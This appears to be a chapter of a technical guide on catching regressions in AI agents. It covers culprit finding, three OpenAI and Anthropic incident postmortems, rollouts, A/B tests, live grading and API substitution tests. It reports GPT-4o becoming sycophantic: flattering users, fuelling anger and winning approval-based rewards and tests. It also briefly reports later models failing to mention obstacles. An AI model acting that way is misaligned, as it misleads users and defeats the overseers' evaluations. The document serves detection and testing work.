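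*Flake Aware Culprit Finding* (Henderson, Dorward and colleagues, 2023) describes Google's method for finding the change that caused a failure when tests are flaky. The method assigns a probability to each change being the culprit, and another to the possibility that none is. After each test, it updates the probabilities with Bayes' rule, then tests near the point where their running total reaches one half. Google gives higher starting probabilities to changes in files closely connected to the test, and uses each test's history to judge whether a failure is likely to be real.

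The comparison with plain bisection covered 13,600 test breakages, about 40% of which had no culprit. When there was one, bisection found it 96.1% of the time and the new method 97.5%. The new method's advantage was much larger for breakages that were only flakes.

Google's version treats a pass as completely reliable, so the shop has to change one part of the calculation. In an example with four changes, A to D, each change and "no culprit" start with a probability of 20%. The shop runs one trial on the version that contains A and B but not C and D. A good version passes 98% of the time.

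| Assumption about a faulty version | Result | A and B, each | C, D and no culprit, each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always fails | Pass | 0% | 33% |
| Always fails | Fail | 49% | 1% |
| Passes half the time | Pass | 13% | 25% |
| Passes half the time | Fail | 47% | 2% |

One pass on an ordinary test rules out versions A and B. A pass by the agent only makes them about half as likely as the others to be at fault, though a failure is still strong evidence against them. The search therefore needs several passes to rule out a version.

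Before searching for the change that caused the failure, the shop should rerun Monday's version. Henderson and colleagues distrust the result of such a search if the last good version no longer passes, because the cause may be the date or something else outside the code. For the refund agent, that could be a new model served under the same name or a new release of a tool.

Small drops are the hardest to trace. Three steps of bisection for a five-point drop, at about 540 trials per version, would take about 1,600 trials and cost $49 or $8,100, depending on the price per trial. But on a typical day only two of the shop's eight changes touch the agent's configuration, so it may be cheaper to undo both and restore them one at a time, running the suite after each.

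## Regressions that passed the tests: three incidents and the checks after release

A search for the responsible change starts once a test has failed. In April 2025, August 2025 and March 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic began releasing changes that made their products worse, and no test stopped them. Both companies later published accounts of what went wrong. They are unusually specific about which tests the changes passed, though outsiders can't check most of the details.

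### A ChatGPT update that tried to please

OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model behind ChatGPT, over 24 and 25 April 2025. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) says that the new version was sycophantic, meaning that it tried to please users by flattering them, validating their doubts, fuelling their anger and urging impulsive actions. About 500 million people used ChatGPT each week at the time, according to *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI's first statement on the incident.

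OpenAI trains its models partly by reinforcement learning. The model writes replies, several reward signals score them, and training makes high-scoring replies more likely. The update added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and changed how the model used memory and newer data. Each change had looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it alone. OpenAI's early assessment was that together the changes weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. People sometimes prefer replies that agree with them, so the ratings probably made the model more sycophantic still.

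OpenAI then tested the combined model. Its offline evaluations, which use fixed sets of prompts, generally looked good. Its safety evaluations, which could block a release, mostly concerned malicious users. In an A/B test, which compares users of the new version with users of the old one, people seemed to like the update. Some expert testers who chatted with the model before release said it "felt" slightly off, but nobody had asked them to look for sycophancy, and some were more worried about changes in tone and style. No evaluation in the release process measured sycophancy, although OpenAI had research projects on related behaviour. OpenAI gave the good test results more weight than a few experts' impressions and released the update.

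By Sunday, early usage and user feedback had convinced OpenAI that something was wrong. It changed the system prompt (the instructions the model receives in every conversation) that night. On Monday it began restoring the previous version of the model, and the rollback took about 24 hours. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* quotes Aidan McLaughlin, a model designer at OpenAI, as saying that the update had launched with a system message that had unintended effects, so training may not have been the only cause.

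OpenAI promised to add sycophancy to its release evaluations and to let problems with a model's behaviour block a launch, even if the only evidence was testers' impressions. It also planned to let volunteers try some models before release.

### Three bugs in Anthropic's servers

Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* describes three bugs that made Claude's replies worse in August and September 2025. None involved a change to the model itself.

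On 5 August, Anthropic's servers began mistakenly sending about 0.8% of requests for the model Sonnet 4 to machines set up for a forthcoming version that could read much longer inputs. On 29 August, a routine change to how the company spread traffic across its machines increased the number of misrouted requests, and in the worst hour, on 31 August, 16% of Sonnet 4 requests were affected. About 30% of people using Claude Code had at least one message misrouted. Some had many, because follow-up requests tended to go to the same wrong machine.

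On 25 August, a wrong setting on one type of machine occasionally gave a high probability to tokens that should have been very unlikely. The answer to a question in English might have a Thai word in the middle, or include code with an obvious syntax error.

A workaround had hidden the remaining bug for months. Anthropic's servers used a fast approximate method to find the most probable tokens before drawing one. In December 2024, its engineers noticed that the most probable token sometimes disappeared at temperature 0, and they added the workaround. In late August 2025, they fixed what they thought was the cause and removed the workaround. This exposed a deeper bug that sometimes made the approximate method return completely wrong candidates, but only with certain batch sizes and model configurations. The same prompt could work once and fail the next time, and turning on debugging tools could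 change the result.

Anthropic had run benchmarks, safety evaluations and spot checks, and it had released changes to small groups of users first. Its evaluations did not capture the problems users were reporting, partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. For instance, a coding agent that writes a syntax error can read the error message, correct the line and still pass the task. Anthropic also admits that it "relied too heavily on noisy evaluations".

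Users started complaining in early August, but their complaints were hard to distinguish from the usual variation in feedback. Anthropic did not open an investigation until late August. When complaints jumped on 29 August, its staff did not immediately connect the increase with that day's traffic change. They fixed or reversed the faults between 2 and 16 September, though one fix had yet to reach Amazon's cloud service. Anthropic's *Model output quality* (2025), a public incident log, marked the incident as resolved on 17 September.

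The company switched to an exact method for finding the most probable tokens and added a test for unexpected characters. It also developed evaluations that better distinguish working servers from broken ones and promised to run quality evaluations continuously on the systems that serve customers.

### Three changes to Claude Code

Users of Claude Code complained again in spring 2026. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, published on 23 April, traces the complaints to three changes in the product around the model. InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* (2026) explains that the symptoms varied widely with when people used the agent and which features they relied on.

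On 4 March, Anthropic lowered the default reasoning effort, a setting for how long the model thinks, from high to medium. At high effort, the model sometimes thought for so long that the program seemed frozen. Anthropic had found in tests that medium effort gave slightly worse results with much less delay. The first complaints soon followed, with users saying the agent seemed less intelligent. Anthropic made the setting easier to find, but most people kept the default, so the company reversed the change on 7 April.

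On 26 March, Anthropic released an optimisation with a bug. Claude Code normally keeps the model's earlier reasoning in the conversation, so its reasons for each edit remain available to the model. If a user had been away for more than an hour, the program was supposed to delete old reasoning once, to make resuming cheaper. Instead, the bug made it delete old reasoning at every later turn in that session. The agent became forgetful and repetitive, and the bug probably drained customers' usage allowances faster.

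The bug got past human and automated code reviews, unit tests, end-to-end tests and use by Anthropic's own staff. It appeared only in sessions that had been idle, and two unrelated experiments made it harder to reproduce. One was a server change that applied only to staff. The other was a change to how the program displayed the model's thinking, which suppressed the bug in most command-line sessions. Anthropic took over a week to find the cause and fixed the bug on 10 April.

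On 16 April, Anthropic added a line to the system prompt that limited the agent to 25 words between tool calls and 100 words in its final reply, unless the task required more detail. Several weeks of internal testing had shown no regressions. During the investigation, engineers used a broader set of evaluations and removed lines from the prompt to measure each line's effect (ablation). One evaluation showed a 3% drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, and Anthropic removed the line on 20 April.

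The company promised to run a broad suite of evals on each model for every change to Claude Code's system prompt, and to keep testing the effect of individual lines. It also said that more of its staff would use the exact version customers have. Changes that might make the agent less capable would run for a "soak period" before a wider release.

### Why the tests missed them

The three incidents involved seven changes.

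| Change | In use for about | Why testing did not stop it | Ordinary software fault? |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o update | 5 days | No test measured sycophancy, and OpenAI overruled its testers' doubts | No |
| Misrouted requests | 30 days before the first fix | Few requests affected at first, and the fault lay in live traffic | Yes |
| Stray characters | 8 days | Rare errors, with no test for them | Yes |
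| Wrong candidate tokens | 9 to 18 days, depending on the model | Appeared only under certain server conditions | Yes |
| Lower reasoning effort | 34 days | Tests showed a small loss, which Anthropic accepted | No |
| Deleted reasoning | 15 days | Needed an idle session, and staff used a different version | Yes |
| Length limit | 4 days | The first suite did not detect the loss | No |

Four of the seven were ordinary software faults, which would have been easier to find with conventional tests and monitoring than with better evaluations of the model. A unit test could have caught the deleted reasoning without calling a model. The test would start a conversation, move a simulated clock forward by 61 minutes, send two more messages and check that the second request still contains the reasoning from the first. A server can log each request's length and the type of machine that handled it, and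 raise an alarm when a short request reaches a machine reserved for long ones.

A general evaluation suite had little chance of detecting the misrouting in its first weeks. If 0.8% of requests were misrouted and their pass rate was ten percentage points lower than the rest, the overall rate would fall by 0.08 points. Detecting that by comparing pass rates would take about 1.7 million trials of each version. Even with 16% of requests misrouted, the overall rate would fall by only 1.6 points. But a small share of misrouted requests can affect a much larger share of users. If someone sends 50 requests and each has an independent 0.8% chance of being misrouted, there is a 33% chance that at least one is.

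OpenAI tested its changes together in the combined model before release, but none of its release tests measured sycophancy, so more trials would not have helped. Similarly, a test suite can't show that the refund agent has become too generous unless it includes customers who should be refused.

Ablation could have found the harmful length limit before release, but it can be expensive. If the refund agent's prompt has 40 lines, removing one line at a time and running 200 tasks on each version, including the full prompt, takes 8,200 trials. Those cost $246 at three cents per trial or $41,000 at $5. At the 5% significance level, about two of the 40 lines would seem to matter by chance alone, so the shop would have to retest any line that stood out. Removing one line at a time can also miss combinations. If two lines both tell the agent to be brief, deleting either may change nothing. Anthropic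 found that the length limit caused harm in combination with other prompt changes.

The remaining cause is that the companies saw warnings and set them aside. OpenAI had its testers' impressions, and Anthropic had results showing that lower effort made the agent slightly worse. Both decisions seemed reasonable, since testers can be wrong and users had complained about the delay. But OpenAI treated users' approval as evidence against its testers' doubts, although the testers' job was to notice problems that measures of approval might miss.

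### Releasing to a few users first

In a staged rollout, a company gives a new version to a small share of users, watches for problems, and then widens the release step by step. Engineers call the first group a canary. If something goes wrong, it affects fewer people, and the company can switch them back to the previous version.

A small group also produces little evidence. If the shop handles 2,000 refund conversations a week and sends 5% of them to a new version, that version handles about 14 conversations on the first day. A fault that affects one conversation in 100 has a 13% chance of appearing that day. The chance rises to 63% after a week, but somebody still has to notice the fault when it appears.

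Anthropic's canaries did not reveal its server bugs in 2025. The misrouting became much worse weeks after it began, because of a separate traffic change that looked routine. A team that watches a release closely for two days and then relaxes would miss the increase. Soak periods are better suited to faults that take time to appear, such as one that appears only after an hour's pause, as long as the test group includes people who pause that long.

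OpenAI's rollout took only about a day, and the problem became clear two days after it ended. A slower rollout would have exposed fewer people, but it might have delayed the feedback that revealed the problem. Reversing the update took another day, so the quick change to the system prompt was a useful temporary fix.

### What an A/B test measures

A staged rollout becomes an A/B test if the company assigns users to the two versions at random and compares the results. Random assignment matters because customers who volunteer to try the shop's new agent might be more patient or have simpler problems than the rest.

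If one conversation in ten goes to the new agent, the comparison needs about 340 conversations with it, or 12 days, to detect a fall in correct outcomes from 90% to 85%. Splitting customers evenly shortens this to about four days but exposes about 540 of them to the new agent. Both estimates assume that the shop can tell which conversations ended correctly.

Customer ratings don't measure whether an agent grants refunds correctly. Suppose 20% of customers who ask for a refund are not entitled to one. The old agent refuses them, while the new one refunds everyone. If 95% of customers who get a refund give a thumbs-up and 30% of those who are refused do, the old agent's approval rate is 82% and the new one's is 95%. The new agent therefore scores 13 points higher in the A/B test, even though it wrongly refunds one in five of these customers.

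This is close to what happened to OpenAI. Its A/B tests looked at thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, users' choices between two replies, and how much people used the model. The update had also added thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the training rewards, so a model that had learned to win approval by agreeing with people would tend to do well in the tests too. The shop can reduce this risk by comparing measures that don't depend on customers' approval, such as the amount refunded per customer and the share of refunds that managers later judge to be improper.

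### Grading live conversations

A company can grade a random sample of real conversations instead of asking users whether they liked a reply. OpenAI measured sycophancy this way when it released GPT-5, its next major model. The *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) compares gpt-5-main, the faster of the system's two main models, with the most recent GPT-4o.

| Measurement | GPT-4o | gpt-5-main |
|---|---|---|
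| Sycophancy score on fixed test conversations (lower is better) | 0.145 | 0.052 |
| Share of sampled live replies that were sycophantic, free users | Baseline | 69% lower |
| Share of sampled live replies that were sycophantic, paid users | Baseline | 75% lower |

The offline score fell by 64%, roughly in line with the live results, although the offline test used conversations likely to provoke sycophancy and the live one sampled ordinary replies during early A/B tests. OpenAI called the live figures preliminary. It had used a sycophancy score as a reward while training the model, so if the graders in training and in the tests missed similar kinds of sycophancy, the results may overstate the improvement.

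Live grading can begin within minutes of a release, but finding a rare fault takes longer. If two managers at the shop read 50 random conversations a week between them, their sample will include a fault that affects 1% of conversations in only 39% of weeks. Code can check all 2,000 conversations for a claimed refund that the payments database doesn't show, or for Thai characters in a reply to an English message. Such errors should almost never happen, so a few cases are enough to justify an investigation.

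A model grader falls between these two. The earlier grader accepts 95% of good outputs and rejects 80% of bad ones, so if the share of bad conversations doubles from 2% to 4%, its rejection rate rises from 6.5% to 8%. With 300 graded conversations a week, that rate has a standard error of about 1.5 points, so the change would be too small to detect in one week's results.

Live grading detects only what the rubric covers. If OpenAI had graded live conversations in April 2025 for accuracy and helpfulness alone, it could have missed the sycophancy, as its offline tests did. Anthropic's privacy rules also limit when engineers can read users' conversations, especially ones users have not sent in as feedback, and this made the 2025 bugs harder to reproduce.

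### Complaints from users

Users helped reveal the problems in all three incidents. They can notice faults that nobody thought to measure, and they use a product in more ways than a test suite covers. Anthropic says it was able to find and fix the 2026 problems because people sent in feedback or posted specific, reproducible examples.

The delay varied from days to weeks. OpenAI recognised its problem within two days of finishing the rollout, probably because the update changed the model's manner in so many conversations. Anthropic took about three weeks to open its investigation in 2025. In 2026 it began looking into reports in early March and removed the last cause on 20 April.

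Rare faults are slow to show up in complaints. If the refund agent mishandles an extra 0.8% of 2,000 weekly conversations, 16 more customers a week get a wrong outcome. If one in ten complains, the shop gets one or two extra complaints a week. Nobody would notice the increase, because the shop averages 20 complaints a week and chance alone produces 25 or more in about one week out of six. A jump to 35 would be a clear warning, because chance alone would cause it less than once in 500 weeks.

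The programmer Simon Willison notes in *Claude Opus 4.1 and Opus 4 degraded quality* that complaints about models getting worse often turn out to be unfounded. He found the August 2025 case notable because Anthropic confirmed a decline, which lasted 56.5 hours for Opus 4.1. A company that has seen many unfounded complaints may be slow to believe new ones.

People are also less likely to report faults they enjoy. Some ChatGPT users objected to the flattery, but others had preferred the new version in the A/B test. Complaints are most useful when the shop links each one to the transcript of the conversation and the version of the agent involved. The shop can then compare complaint rates between versions and turn confirmed failures into new tasks.

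### Testing which model an API is serving

When a company builds on somebody else's model, the provider or a reseller may also change what it serves through its API (the interface that programs use to send requests) without telling anyone. *Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) describes a statistical test for such changes. The tester collects replies to the same prompts from the API and from a trusted reference, then tests whether both sets could have come from the same distribution. For an open-weight model, the reference can be a copy that the tester runs. Otherwise it can be an earlier sample from the same API, which reveals later changes but not whether the API was serving the right model to begin with.

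Two replies from the same model usually differ, so the method compares how similar they are on average. It counts the positions at which two replies have the same character or token, and then calculates

distance = (average similarity within the reference sample) + (average similarity within the API sample) − 2 × (average similarity between the samples)

Suppose pairs of replies match at 30 positions on average within each sample but at only 22 between the samples. The distance is 30 + 30 − 2 × 22 = 16. A permutation test can then shuffle replies between the two samples to check whether chance could explain a distance that large.

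The test typically detected quantization and hidden watermarks 77.4% of the time, using an average of ten replies per prompt. It detected 16-bit versions, which are closest to the full-precision originals, much less often. In summer 2024, Gao and colleagues tested 31 API endpoints, each a company's service for one of four Llama models, and flagged 11. Each audit cost less than $1. Liang co-founded Together AI, one of the nine companies tested, whose endpoints all passed. The paper discloses this connection and says the company did not see the results before publication.

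A flagged endpoint is different but not necessarily worse. On programming tasks, larger distances correlated only moderately with larger differences in accuracy. The shop should therefore treat a failed test as a reason to run its own evaluation suite.

Later methods made frequent checks much cheaper. The method in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) sends the letter "x", asks for one token in reply, and records the probabilities the model gave to the most likely tokens. These contain more information than the token itself. Hourly checks would cost about 14 cents a year at GPT-4.1's prices, compared with $146 for the method of Gao and colleagues. The cheaper method was also better at detecting small changes in five open-weight models.

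The team monitored 189 endpoints over more than four months and found 37 suspected changes, none of them on OpenAI's 19 endpoints. No provider confirmed a change, so some of the 37 may be false alarms, although the threshold was strict. The method compares one day of hourly readings with the next, so it should detect a change within about a day. However, only 23% of the endpoints that responded on OpenRouter, which gives access to many providers, returned the probabilities the method needs.

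Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026), in *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*, removed that requirement by using prompts for which the two most likely first tokens are almost exactly tied. Either token can appear at temperature 0, because the server's arithmetic varies slightly with its load. Even a small change to the model tends to break the tie, so one of the tokens stops appearing. The team sent up to five such prompts three times a day to each of 53 endpoints for 23 days and found eight lasting changes. One matched a public announcement that Together AI had redirected requests for a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model to a 14-billion-parameter one. To exclude brief fluctuations, the team counted only changes that lasted at least four days, so confirming a change took at least that long.

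In *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?*, Miao, Huang and colleagues (2026) present a test for whether a reseller is serving the model it advertises. They ask the model to pick from a short list of options, such as letters, numbers or colours, because different models tend to pick different options. They ask five such questions 50 times each and compare the answers with stored ones from the genuine model. For the four models in the cost analysis, the test was right more than 99.5% of the time and cost 0.3 to 4.8 cents per audit. But a change in settings could make it reject the genuine model.

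A reseller can make substitution harder to detect by sending only some requests to a cheaper model. It may also recognise test questions and send those to the genuine model. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) therefore tries to make its test prompts look like ordinary traffic. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026), which applied the test by Gao and colleagues to unofficial resellers, warns that passing it does not certify that a reseller is honest.

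Accidental misrouting creates the same difficulty as selective substitution. When 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests went to the wrong machines, an audit of 250 requests would have included about two of them, too few to notice. These tests would have missed the 2026 problems, which were in Claude Code and did not affect Anthropic's API. A test could have shown that the GPT-4o update changed the model, but not that it made the model sycophantic.

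These tests are still cheap enough for the shop to run daily on its pinned model, but it should set a strict threshold. If nothing changed, a daily test would raise about 18 false alarms a year at the usual 5% level and about one every three years at the 0.1% level.

### What the companies have reported since

OpenAI has published evidence on part of its promise. The GPT-5 results show that OpenAI now measures sycophancy before release and in live use. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card*, from October 2025, added evaluation sets, including one on emotional reliance. But the sycophancy results don't include a score at which OpenAI would stop a launch, so they don't show whether such problems now block releases. OpenAI also released GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in November 2026 even though they failed more often to mention obstacles.

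Anthropic does not appear to have published results from the continuous production evaluations it promised in 2025. In its 2026 account, Anthropic says it could "immediately" confirm that its API and the servers behind it were unaffected. That may reflect better monitoring since the earlier incident, but Anthropic doesn't explain how it checked. It also says that neither its evaluations nor internal use at first reproduced the problems users reported, as had happened the year before. The 2025 promises mostly concerned the servers, but the new faults were in the product built on top of them.

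After the deleted-reasoning bug, Anthropic gave its automated code reviewer the faulty change again. Opus 4.7 found the bug when it could read all the relevant code, but Opus 4.6 did not. This test covered only one bug and did not measure how many false alarms the reviewer raises. InfoQ's *Anthropic Says Nobody Needs a Mental Model of Claude Code* (2026) reports that Claude was writing roughly 90% of the team's code by October. One change went through more than fifty rounds of review overnight, and the team said there was a control it did not yet have.
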